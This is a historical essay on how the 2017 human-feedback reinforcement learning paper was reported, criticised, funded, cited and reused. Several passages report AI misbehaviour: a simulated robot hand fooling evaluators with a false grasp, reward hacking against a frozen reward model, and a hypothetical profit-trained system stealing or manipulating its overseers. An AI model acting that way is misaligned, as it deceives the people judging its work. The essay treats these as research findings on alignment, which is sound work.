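Reviewer 1 had expected the paper to attract attention from the research community. It also got some press, though Amodei called it only "a little bit of media coverage". Many journalists wrote about two powerful organisations joining forces against a machine uprising. Wired's headline was "Two Giants Of AI Team Up To Head Off The Robot Apocalypse". In *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*, Patel wrote for the news site Inverse that the study addressed how to keep autonomous systems from rebelling. Engadget's July article started with robots that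 exterminate or subjugate the human race and ended with the hope that such collaborations could keep machines from becoming "smart enough to destroy us all", although the method does nothing to limit how smart a machine becomes.

Axios, in a short summary of Wired's article, introduced the work as an effort to make sure that AI never acts against humanity's interest. Amodei had been trying to avoid this kind of talk. Axios quoted him as saying that the best response to worries about AI is to study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today", which he thought "a lot saner" than warning of a problem fifty years away.

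Much of the approval was for the collaboration itself. The two laboratories had similar research programmes and were competing for the same small pool of researchers, so a joint paper was unusual enough to put in a headline. Wiblin wrote in the summary of his interview that OpenAI was cooperating closely with DeepMind so that they would share safety research and avoid a race to deploy technology before anyone had shown it to be safe. If that cooperation worked, it would have been valuable even if the algorithm had failed. But a paper about video games by six people was weak evidence of how the two organisations would behave once they had products to sell.

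The most useful independent opinion of the result came from Markus Wulfmeier, a robotics researcher at Oxford, in The Verge's article *This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety*. He said a programmer could define the goal of some simple tasks more quickly than a person could teach it. But he thought it increasingly important to make human supervision more effective, and called the paper "a small step in the right direction". Leike was more hopeful. He told The Verge that the same setup already worked on both simulated robots and the more complex Atari games, which suggested it would scale further, and he proposed more varied 3D environments as the next test. The Register, Engadget and Inverse quoted nobody from outside the two laboratories.

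Engadget was the harshest critic of the method's practicality. It called the work an encouraging breakthrough but "not widely applicable", because the feedback took far too much time. That was wrong for the tasks in the paper, which needed only a few hours of cheap labour. It was fair for driving or tech support in 2017, and close to what Leike and colleagues had conceded. Engadget and Amodei disagreed mostly about the future. He expected researchers to find ways of getting more out of each hour of supervision, a possibility Engadget didn't mention.

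Some articles got the facts wrong in ways that made the method look better than it was:

- Patel wrote that conventional RL had taken two hours to produce an awkward backflip, against 45 minutes with human feedback. The two hours were the time that OpenAI's staff spent writing the reward function.
- The Verge listed telling a robot arm to pick up a ball among the method's successes. This was apparently the grasping task in which the robot had fooled its evaluators. The Verge also illustrated the method with Q*bert, one of the games on which, by DeepMind's own account, it had failed.
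- Futurism's *Humans Teaching Robots* turned DeepMind's "crucial part of any safety system" into the claim that letting people correct bad behaviour "ensures safety".
- AI Business, in *OpenAI & DeepMind Team Up on AI Regulation* (2017), put a new introduction about the need for regulation in front of text that matches The Register's. The paper has nothing to do with regulation.

The omissions mattered more than these slips. Engadget explained reward hacking well, using the example of someone tidying a room by shoving everything into a closet, and presented human feedback as the answer. It didn't mention that both laboratories had caught their new system cheating too. The false grasp would have been easy to explain and memorable, but The Register, The Verge, Engadget and Inverse all left it out. They also left out the earlier research on learning from human judgments, although OpenAI had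 linked to several examples near the top of its post. The laboratories had improved an old method and found new ways to cheat it, but a reader who relied on the press would have concluded that they had invented a way to stop AI from cheating.

OpenAI's own people contributed to the dramatic version. In October the Wall Street Journal ran *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat*, an essay by Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders (Sutskever and Amodei, 2017). It began with an OpenAI system that had beaten the best solo players of the video game Dota 2. A short text printed with the essay said that the way to create AI that poses no threat to humanity is to teach it to work with humans, and cited the method that OpenAI had designed with DeepMind. An editor may have written that text and the headline, but the text claimed much more than the "one little bit of progress" that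 Amodei had described in July.

By the end of the year the paper had become background in news coverage. In December Fortune asked in a headline whether AI could "break free and kill us all". The article was about simple grid-based games that DeepMind had built to test whether learning algorithms behave safely. It gave one sentence to DeepMind's work with OpenAI, and the reporter, David Meyer, concluded that there might be something to be said for a little human feedback. None of this coverage gave much space to uses of the method other than preventing disasters. The Register put Amodei's remark about writing and tech support in the last sentence of its article.

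### Doubts among alignment researchers

People who worked on AI safety were not sure that the paper counted as safety work. Amodei told Wiblin that many of his colleagues at OpenAI took long-term safety seriously but doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. He and Christiano had written the paper partly to show them how. He said some readers now understood what he meant by safety work, while others replied that it was machine learning and they couldn't see how it connected to AGI. He planned more papers to make the connection clearer, but admitted that the sceptics might be right if the most powerful systems ended up working very differently.

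One of the warmest responses came in June from a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. The commenter called the work the most hopeful thing they had seen in AI in years, but disliked its "neural network black magic". Christiano and Amodei both replied in the thread. The method does make faults in the goal harder to find. When a programmer writes a bad reward function, someone can read it and find the fault, as OpenAI did with the points for the boat's targets, but a reward model stores the goal in many thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret. Amodei shared the concern at least in part, because in both of his July interviews he named transparency, the study of why a neural network does what it does, as a leading open problem. He told Wiblin that it could show whether a system was doing the right thing for the wrong reasons.

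The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that approached alignment mainly through mathematics and logic, gave the paper one line among six news links in its July newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reposted. MIRI (2017) described the work as a collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI and added no comment. Amodei told Wiblin that he disagreed with some people at MIRI who considered disaster the default outcome, or thought that avoiding it required solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. He distrusted any research that experiments could not correct, because people easily fool themselves. Kaufman had reached a similar view of mathematical safety work in 2015.

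The most detailed criticism from someone with a MIRI background was about Christiano's larger plans. Jessica Taylor, whose departure MIRI reported in its *July 2017 Newsletter*, published *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* that summer. Taylor focused on ALBA, Christiano's proposal for building powerful AI in stages. A person trains a weak system, then works with copies of it to train a stronger one, and the process repeats, with each system supposed to stay as well-intentioned as the last. Taylor didn't discuss the experiments with video clips, but they are relevant because ALBA also depends on training systems from an overseer's judgments. The experiments tried the simplest case, in which one unaided person judges one weak system.

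Taylor objected that ALBA covers only systems that get their abilities from learning, not from search or logic. Learning needs feedback, which is available for some abilities and missing for others. A system can learn to recognise objects because someone can tell it when it is wrong. People can give feedback on philosophy too, but that doesn't explain how anyone comes to reason well about it, since the person giving the feedback needs a method of their own. The tasks in the 2017 paper are all easy to give feedback on, because anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet. Jessica Yung, advertising a Cambridge seminar on the paper that November, suggested that the approach might extend from physical behaviour to learning moral values. Taylor's argument is a reason to doubt that this would be straightforward.

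Taylor also found the plan hard to test. It rested on several claims that seemed plausible, such as that an overseer could understand what a more capable system was doing. Proving them would require a theory of how people with limited time and computing power reason, and no adequate theory existed. Taylor had come to think that merely plausible arguments are a poor basis for action in this field, because they rarely come with a model strong enough to prove anything.

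Christiano replied that the essay mostly described his position correctly. He agreed that AI could advance by other routes, but argued that learning was already the main ingredient of powerful systems, which made it more urgent and easier to study. He also expected it to pose the harder safety problems. Later developments have supported his focus on learning, since the most capable systems of the following years were neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of data. He conceded more about proof, saying he didn't expect a formal argument for every part of his plan. He aimed instead for plausible assumptions about how systems behave, with very good evidence for them.

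Another commenter doubted that such evidence could ever be good enough, and asked how researchers who had seen a system behave acceptably in a great many situations could rule out a rare case in which it didn't. Christiano replied that he could sensibly use a toaster without any theory of how its engineer thought, provided that he was more capable than the engineer, had watched the work for tricks and had checked that the toaster made toast. The commenter thought a toaster was too easy an example, and compared a learned system to a microprocessor, which can contain flaws or hidden backdoors that are very hard to find. Christiano's analogy depends on the overseer being the more capable party. Every contractor who compared clips in 2017 was more capable than the system being trained, yet evaluators still mistook a simulated robot hand's false grasp for a real one.

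Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, described a similar experience of arguing with Christiano in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a later essay on the successor to ALBA. He complained that Christiano's answers would settle one objection locally while, in his view, making other difficulties worse. Taylor was more generous in her essay, crediting ALBA with significantly improving her understanding of alignment and praising Christiano for attempting a solution to the whole problem when others offered lists of research questions. Amodei, Christiano's co-author, told Wiblin that few people had done more than Christiano to promote clear thinking about safety and connect it to existing AI. This praise was for Christiano's thinking over several years, and it is little evidence of whether comparing video clips had made AI safer.

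Amodei argued that the paper was worthwhile even if doubters were right that concrete safety work wasn't possible in 2017. In that case, he would have spent his time on useful machine learning and could return to safety later, which he said would be fine. If safety work was possible, an early start would be very valuable. This reasoning holds only if the machine learning does no harm in the meantime, for example by bringing AGI closer before anyone knows how to control it. He told Wiblin that his work might speed up progress a little, but that the effect was probably minor.

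## Who paid for the work, and how donors judged it

Amodei could take that gamble with his time because OpenAI paid his salary. He and his co-authors didn't have to persuade an outside funder that comparing video clips would produce useful results. In their acknowledgements, Christiano and colleagues thank OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting the collaboration and mention no grant. They also thank the contractors who compared the clips, naming four.

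### Salaries and a few hundred dollars of labelling

The contractors' work cost little. They gave the feedback in thirteen of the published runs, seven on Atari games and six on robots. At 5,500 comparisons per game, 700 per robot and three to five seconds per comparison, that comes to 36 to 59 hours of judging. At the US minimum wage, which the team used for its own estimate, that would cost less than $450. Training sessions, abandoned runs and better pay would raise the figure, but probably not to the cost of one researcher for a month.

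Most of the cost was the researchers' time. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest article on AI Impacts, a site that studies the future of AI, very loosely estimated that a safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Nobody has published how long the six authors spent on the paper, but at that rate three months each would have cost $450,000, about a thousand times as much as the contractors' time.

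OpenAI could afford this. It took in $33.2 million in 2017, nearly all from donations, and spent $28.7 million, about half of it on pay, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The six best-paid researchers listed that year earned between $424,000 and $749,000. Amodei first appears in the 2018 filing, with pay of $384,000. DeepMind's half of the team had Google's financial backing.

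A laboratory that pays for its own research usually leaves no public application stating what the researchers expect, and no review scores, which a historian would normally use to find out who believed in a project. Staffing is a better guide here because safety researchers were scarce. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI had between 0.5 and 1.5. The paper had six authors, so the two laboratories evidently thought the experiment deserved a good part of their safety effort for a while. This suggests confidence in the next experiment, but is little evidence of whether they foresaw a product.

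One donor had supported Christiano's work earlier. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, which advises a Facebook co-founder and his wife on their giving, had contributed $1,186,000. Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, was to receive $50,000 for a project called *Counterfactual Human Oversight*.

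Christiano's proposal addressed the problem that human control of each decision becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves. He wanted to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if they had been involved. A reward model also stands in for an absent person, although it predicts what the person would prefer, not what they would do. Of all the donors, those who funded this small grant came closest to backing the idea before the paper existed.

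### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, three months before the paper appeared, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended a far larger award of $30 million to OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

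Open Philanthropy gave the money as general support, without naming a line of research. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best combined leading research, top talent and an explicit aim of building transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought that if such systems arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than a group that only studied risks.

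Open Philanthropy also explained why it had not simply paid for a research project. It found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would be more useful in a wide range of futures than "supporting any particular line of research". Three months before the paper came out, Karnofsky said cautiously that he intended to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

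OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. A grant for safety research alone might have left a list of projects from early 2017, which we could check for human feedback. Christiano's team had probably begun the experiments by March, given how many they reported in June, but Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the grant don't mention them.

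Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were both its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky may therefore have known a good deal about the work on human feedback. But his support is weak evidence of an independent judgment, since he was backing an organisation that employed his housemates.

Some people thought the money was unimportant. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement as a safety venture, and that it and Open Philanthropy were validating each other. He calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Years later, an anonymous commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founding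 directors, had invited Open Philanthropy to join in even though he didn't need the money.

An anonymous recollection is poor evidence, but OpenAI's finances partly support this one. OpenAI had raised $13.8 million in 2016, and its early assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, as ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reported. If the first $10 million from Open Philanthropy arrived in 2017, it made up about 30% of that year's income. Some of it may have gone towards the authors' salaries, but OpenAI seems unlikely to have cancelled such a cheap project without that money.

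A dedicated grant would not have proved that the donor expected success either, because a donor can fund several projects it expects to fail in the hope that one succeeds. In a December 2017 talk, published as *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018), Karnofsky described the Rockefeller Foundation's support for improved crops, which many people credit with saving more than a billion lives. He said it would be fine to try ten things like that and have only one work.

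### How small the field was

Estimates of what the world spent on AI safety in 2017 differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $6.56 million | Spending on AI safety in 2016, as AI Impacts estimated it |
| $10.5 million | AI Impacts' forecast for 2017, which it called a very loose guess |
| About $40 million | Open Philanthropy's awards on AI risk in 2017, some of them spread over several years |
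| $28.7 million | Everything OpenAI spent in 2017, on safety or anything else |

AI Impacts tried to count money when researchers spent it, and included only work that explicitly aimed to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from superintelligent machines. It published the forecast in February, before the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy's total comes from Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, which counted awards in the year the foundation recommended them. The OpenAI grant made up three quarters of the $40 million, and most of OpenAI's work was general AI research. Adding that grant to the safety budget would make the field look several times larger than it was.

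A later survey, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, cites the same article for a 2017 total of about $9 million, which is lower than the article's own forecast. Any such total is uncertain because laboratories don't publish what they spend on safety. The survey estimated company spending by multiplying the guessed size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. For four companies in 2023 this gave $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. The money behind the 2017 paper was also company spending, which is poorly measured.

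In August, Christiano (2017), who co-wrote the paper, used *Funding for alignment research* to offer about $120,000 for independent work, at $10,000 a month. He made clear that his employers were not involved. The money would pay for one researcher for a year, a noticeable sum in a field of this size.

### Praise for the paper, money for others

At least one important funder saw promise in the paper within months. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, called learning from human feedback "a really promising research direction" in the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He connected it with Christiano's wider idea of act-based agents, and listed reward learning and reliability in unfamiliar situations as the two priorities for technical research. Dewey was also pleased that safety teams at two potential competitors were working together, but said that Open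 Philanthropy was not directly funding the collaboration or playing a role in it.

The foundation was helping to pay for a laboratory whose work its specialist admired, but it had not chosen that work. Dewey valued the research for safety reasons similar to Amodei's, and could do so without predicting that anyone would use it to build a chatbot.

That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. As it explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it had given MIRI $500,000 the year before despite strong reservations about the institute's research. It increased the sum largely because a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy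 had found no comparable researcher who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

One reader's opinion thus helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI millions of dollars, though it said it would not normally make such a grant on that basis alone. It also gave weight to MIRI's thoughtfulness and distinctive perspective, and worried less than before that a large grant would look like an endorsement. Most of its technical advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, and it concluded only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

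Open Philanthropy's lead on technical safety research had preferred a different approach to MIRI's earlier that year. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* gave a tentative 25% chance that this part of MIRI's research would prove applicable, and a tentative 75% chance that other work was more promising, especially "learning to reason from humans", which is much closer to Christiano's programme than to logical induction. The foundation's grants therefore don't show how it ranked the ideas. MIRI depended on donations, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, whereas the researchers working on human feedback already had salaries.

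A pseudonymous donor reached a similar conclusion in December and published the reasoning. The donor reviewed the year's AI safety papers and compared each organisation's output with its budget. Christiano and colleagues' paper was possibly the donor's favourite of the year. The donor thought the method worked significantly better than expected, and welcomed the cooperation between OpenAI and DeepMind. The donor admitted that the choice was unsurprising, because Christiano and Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a prominent list of research questions, the year before.

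This went beyond the polite approval that many safety researchers gave the paper. The donor gave little credit to research that makes today's systems safer without addressing the larger dangers, believing that it probably brings unsafe human-level AI closer, but did not apply that criticism to the 2017 paper. The donor had once thought that Christiano's ideas had little in common with mainstream machine learning, but now considered them a promising way to bring safety into it.

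The donor praised the paper partly for applying Christiano's ideas about bootstrapping, in which people train an AI system that then trains another. This description loosely fits, because people trained the reward model and the reward model trained the policy. The donor was also right that the paper belonged to a larger plan. But the experiments included nothing like the later stages of ALBA, where a trained system helps a person oversee a stronger one, and this most difficult step of the plan was still untested.

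The donor instead gave significant amounts to MIRI and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that studies several kinds of disaster, and a much smaller amount to AI Impacts. The donor published this decision in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

The donor explained that some of the organisations doing the best work were already well funded. OpenAI and DeepMind fit that description, though the review didn't assess them as candidates for donations. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had spent only about $117,000 in 2017 and produced a great deal with it. MIRI had spent about $1.9 million and wanted to grow. The donor thought MIRI's year had lacked a major paper, and gave it no further credit for logical induction, which had counted in its favour in the previous review. But MIRI's research was a long shot that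 almost nobody else would attempt. The donor had also been a summer fellow there and disclosed friendships with its staff.

A donor who considers what an extra dollar will achieve can reasonably admire one piece of work and fund another. Another $10,000 would have made little difference to OpenAI but increased the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's budget by more than 8%. The donations therefore aren't evidence that donors thought MIRI's papers were better or that human feedback had no future.

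### Later grants for human feedback

Open Philanthropy did not ask for research on human feedback by name until more than four years after the paper. Before that, a member of its staff said in an online discussion that the foundation was very unsure whether to actively promote such work, and that other kinds of safety research had so far received more money and researchers' time. The same person doubted that companies were doing much more of it for commercial reasons, because it didn't seem very profitable yet. By then, OpenAI already had people applying the method to language models.

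*Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, a request for proposals published in October 2021, offered up to $1 million per project for up to two years. Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote its main text, presented rewards from human evaluators as one possible way to give large neural networks desirable objectives, then asked for research on how this could fail. "Techniques for enhancing human feedback" was one of four research directions. The others were forecasting risks, understanding how neural networks work internally, and making AI truthful.

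Cotra, who wrote the section on feedback, argued that training a powerful system on human feedback was much safer than training it to maximise a simple measure such as quarterly profit. A system trained on profit alone might steal, or manipulate whoever kept the accounts, if that was the easiest way to raise the reported figure. Human evaluators could mark down blatant theft, but they might approve financial contracts too complicated for them to recognise as theft. If they rejected everything they didn't understand, the system would be much less useful and might lose out to one trained on profit alone. Cotra therefore wanted ways for people to judge work they could not have done themselves, such as non-experts assessing medical or legal advice. The experiments would preferably use GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, or a similar system.

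In 2017 the donors' specialists wanted to know whether people could teach a machine at all with a practical amount of effort. By 2021 Open Philanthropy treated that as settled and was paying for work on the weakness that the false grasp had exposed. In April 2022 it announced $14.5 million for the whole round in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Good Ventures, the foundation whose money it directs, lists a later total of $16.6 million. Seven of the 24 recipients originally announced were to work on human feedback, six of them at universities, where researchers usually need outside money for this kind of experiment.

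## How often it was cited and reused, beside other alignment papers of its time

Researchers normally cite the papers they build on, so citations are a measure of influence. The measure is rough, because researchers also cite papers they have barely read, but citations come from a much wider group than the reviewers, journalists and donors who commented in 2017.

### Fifteenth at its conference

Paper Digest, a company that makes research search tools, ranks each year's NIPS (now NeurIPS) papers by how often later papers and granted patents cite them. Its *Most Influential NIPS Papers (2024-05 Version)* (2024) lists 15 papers per year. The March 2026 edition ranks *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* 15th for 2017, which is the last spot if that edition also lists 15 papers per year.

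Fifteenth place puts the paper in the top 2.2% of those accepted by the conference, which took 679 of 3,240 submissions (Abel, 2017, *NIPS 2017 Notes*). The competition was also unusually strong, as it included the paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network used in ChatGPT and almost every other language model.

Comparing papers from one conference also corrects for age and for the growth of machine learning, both of which distort a raw citation count. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that publications and citations both grew faster after 2015 in all five subfields it covers. In a field growing like that, almost any respectable paper from 2017 will be cited more each year for years. General growth can't explain the paper's rank, because the other 678 papers had the same advantage, but growth in one topic may well explain it,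 since research on language models has expanded far more than research on simulated robots.

A rank doesn't show when the citations came. Most of them probably came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because until then too few researchers worked on related problems to supply them. The best evidence is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which sorted papers into clusters by their citations to one another. *Exploring Clusters* identified three clusters on reward learning, meaning research on systems that learn what their goal should be. Together these held 4,039 papers from all years, about 0.2% of the 1.9 million papers in the AI clusters. The largest of the three was mostly about robots that learn from demonstrations, and researchers in that area had little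 reason to cite a method based on comparisons. Reward-learning research could therefore have given the 2017 paper a few thousand citations at most, and in practice far fewer.

Christiano and colleagues seem to have noticed the new readers. They revised their preprint in July 2017 and did not post another version until February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT came out. The 2023 file was one kilobyte larger than the previous one.

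### What citations showed before ChatGPT

The three most-cited works in the reward-learning clusters were a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstration and two papers from 2004 and 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward behind it. The 2017 paper's absence from the top three is weak evidence of neglect, because those works came out 8 to 17 years earlier. Toner and Acharya also warn that reward-learning papers that use deep RL may have ended up in a general deep RL cluster, which their count leaves out. Still, anyone who had used citations in 2021 to find the foundations of reward learning would have found work on robots learning from demonstration, and might have missed the 2017 paper.

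The conference's own labels wouldn't have helped such a person much. The programme lists Christiano and colleagues' poster under ranking and preference learning, game playing, decision and control, reinforcement learning, and robotics, none of which concerns safety or language.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) of the University of Zagreb counted papers on eleven safety topics published up to the end of 2019. Value alignment, the study of how to give machines human goals, was among the topics with few papers, but they called it the most important in the long term and expected learning rewards "from actions and preferences" to matter a great deal. Less than three years after the 2017 paper, however, they were already most interested in its possible sequels. This work, which is close to Christiano's larger plan, involved breaking hard judgments into smaller ones and using each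 trained system to help train the next.

Juric and colleagues add that a good deal of interesting safety research appears only in preprints, blogs or even blog comments. Citation databases cover blogs and comments poorly, so they miss much of the discussion among alignment researchers, including Christiano's exchanges with his critics on LessWrong.

Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on how it is defined. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, tried to collect all research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, partly to help donors compare organisations. For 2019 they found 92 formally written technical papers, 73 of them from organisations with a declared interest in the subject. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* estimates that 31,270 articles were published from 2017 to 2022, more than 5,000 a year.

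The gap of more than fifty to one comes mostly from the definitions. Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that its authors would probably have written even if they weren't worried about transformative AI. That test is hard to apply to work like Christiano's. He and Amodei wrote the 2017 paper for safety reasons, but other researchers had been publishing on preference-based RL for six years without needing such reasons.

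By the broader definition, the average safety article from those years has 45 citations, and the average AI article has 21, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. A paper near the top of a NIPS year has many times more citations than either average. By the narrower definition, a paper could rank highly with a modest number of citations because it had fewer than a hundred competitors a year. Riedel and Deibel call the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive". They write that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, and compare this to Twitter, where the most discussed topics aren't the most important ones.

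### Code, a reproduction and follow-ups

Reuse is better evidence than citation because rebuilding a method takes time. OpenAI made reuse easier in August 2017, less than two months after the preprint, by releasing RL-Teacher, a free implementation of the method. It included the reward model, an example agent and a web page where a person could compare clips. Excluding the agents, it was under 1,000 lines of Python. A reader could in principle use it to teach a simulated robot a new behavior in an afternoon.

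Repeating the Atari experiments from scratch took much longer. Matthew Rahtz described the attempt in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), a blog post that many newcomers to the field have read for its general advice. Rahtz expected the side project to take about three months, but it took about eight and cost roughly $850 in computing. The program learned to play a very simple test game and Pong, and to some extent Enduro, where Rahtz taught the car to stay level with other cars, as Christiano's team had done.

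Rahtz's experience bears on Reviewer 2's claim that the extension was trivial. Rahtz needed eight months despite having a published description of a working method, which Christiano's team lacked when they started. But Rahtz was new to deep RL, so an experienced group would have been faster, and much of the trouble came from deep RL itself, where a small bug can make an agent fail without any error message. Although the post is good evidence that the details were hard to get right, it gives little reason to think learning from comparisons was the hardest of them.

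*Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (2018) was the first substantial follow-up on games. Leike, Legg and Amodei, who had all worked on the 2017 paper, wrote it with Borja Ibarz and two other colleagues. In their method, a person first played the game to give the agent examples to copy, then compared clips as before. The examples help most in games where an agent acting at random never reaches anything worth judging. Across nine games, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven and human players in two, without access to the score. Ibarz and colleagues also looked for reward hacking. They froze a trained reward model, trained a new agent against it, and found cases in which the predicted reward kept rising while the true score didn't.

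Outside the two laboratories, the paper became a starting point for research on robots. Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced *PEBBLE* (2021), which needs much less human feedback. They changed two parts of the 2017 method:

- Before anyone judges a clip, the agent spends some time seeking out unfamiliar situations. The first clips then show varied behaviour, whereas in 2017 they showed a robot twitching at random, from which a person's choice reveals little.
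- The agent stores all its experience, and the software recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. The algorithms of 2017 learned only from recent experience and threw most of the practice away.

With these changes, Lee and colleagues taught Hopper to do a backflip from about 50 comparisons, where Christiano's team had used about 900. This eighteenfold reduction in four years supports Amodei's 2017 prediction that researchers would get more out of each hour of supervision. It also shows that the original method had more room for improvement than the preprint suggested.

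In January 2021, just before *PEBBLE* appeared, a reader named Jun Shern suggested improvements of this kind. Shern had at first skipped the 2017 paper, and wrote that a thousand judgments per task "still sounds like a lot". Shern disliked the idea partly because it recalled the years people had spent labelling data for other kinds of machine learning. But Shern thought that agents would need fewer judgments if they didn't start from a blank slate, and that people could add demonstrations or give feedback in conversation. Ibarz and colleagues had already added demonstrations, and *PEBBLE* soon gave the agent a head start, though by letting it explore the same simulator rather than by giving it general knowledge of the world.

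The 3D experiments that Leike had proposed in 2017 did not appear until 2022, when Rahtz, by then at DeepMind, published some with Leike, Legg and others. Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers applied the method to language, and their work eventually brought the 2017 paper most of its readers.

### Was it a sleeping beauty?

Information scientists call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if few people cite it for years and then many do. A famous example is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" sounds like another, because it received two lukewarm reviews and was presented as a poster years before ChatGPT.

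The older way to identify sleeping beauties is to set thresholds. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) describes a search with four: how long the sleep lasts, how few citations a year count as sleep, how long the paper must stay awake afterwards, and how many citations a year count as being awake. A paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. The 2017 paper's first five years ended in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. That timing fits the pattern well, but the paper was not deeply asleep during those years, because other researchers released code for the method, rebuilt it, published improvements at leading conferences and made it the basis of the B-Pref tests.

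Thresholds are arbitrary, however, and Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a measure that needs none. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measure how far the real curve sags below it. Write c_t for the number of citations in year t after publication, m for the year with the most citations, and c_m for the number in that year. The beauty coefficient is

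B = Σ [ (c₀ + (c_m − c₀) · t / m − c_t) / max(1, c_t) ]

where the sum runs from t = 0 to t = m. The first two terms in the numerator give the height of the line, and the third gives the real count. Dividing by the real count makes the gap matter more in years when few people cited the paper, and the "max" avoids dividing by zero.

Suppose a paper gets 0, 2, 2, 2 and then 10 citations in successive years. The line passes through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so the gaps in the middle three years are 0.5, 3 and 5.5. Dividing each gap by that year's 2 citations and adding the results gives B = 4.5. A paper whose citations grow in a straight line has B = 0, and one that becomes popular early has a negative B. Ke and colleagues cite a 1951 physics paper that few people cited until 1994. Its B is 1,722, while a 1998 paper with a similar but much smaller rise has a B of 22.

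The coefficient B depends on the shape of the citation curve and hardly at all on its height. If every count in the example were a hundred times higher, so that the paper had 200 citations a year before jumping to 1,000, B would still be 4.5. A paper with 200 citations a year is not neglected, so a high B for the 2017 paper wouldn't prove that researchers had overlooked it.

The paper is also too young to have an extreme B. According to *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020), the top 15 papers in Ke's study all have a B above 2,000. If a paper from 2017 received the same number of citations every year through 2024 and then peaked in 2025 at r times that level, its B would be 3.5 × (r − 1). To reach 2,000, the peak would have to be about 570 times the earlier level, so even a paper with only ten citations a year would need about 5,700 in 2025. A B of 22 requires a peak only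 about seven times the earlier level, which a paper could easily reach during a boom in its field. The method has no cut-off above which a paper counts as a sleeping beauty, and Ke and colleagues found none in their data on 22 million papers, where delayed recognition varies continuously.

The growth of the field explains only part of this shape. The Emerging Technology Observatory estimates that the yearly number of AI safety articles grew by 313% between 2017 and 2022, to about four times the starting level. A paper that kept a constant share of the field's citations would also have had about four times as many per year by the end. If that growth was steady, its B would be only about 0.9, because the curve bends gently. General growth can therefore greatly increase a paper's yearly citations, but a paper needs a sudden change in citations to look like a sleeping beauty.

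Ke and colleagues also found that the most extreme sleeping beauties tend to become important in a different discipline from the one they appeared in. The 2017 paper followed a milder version of this pattern. Researchers working on robots, games and AI safety used it from the start, and a much larger group working on language models took it up later. Before that, it was well known in a small field but little known outside it.

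### Five contemporaries

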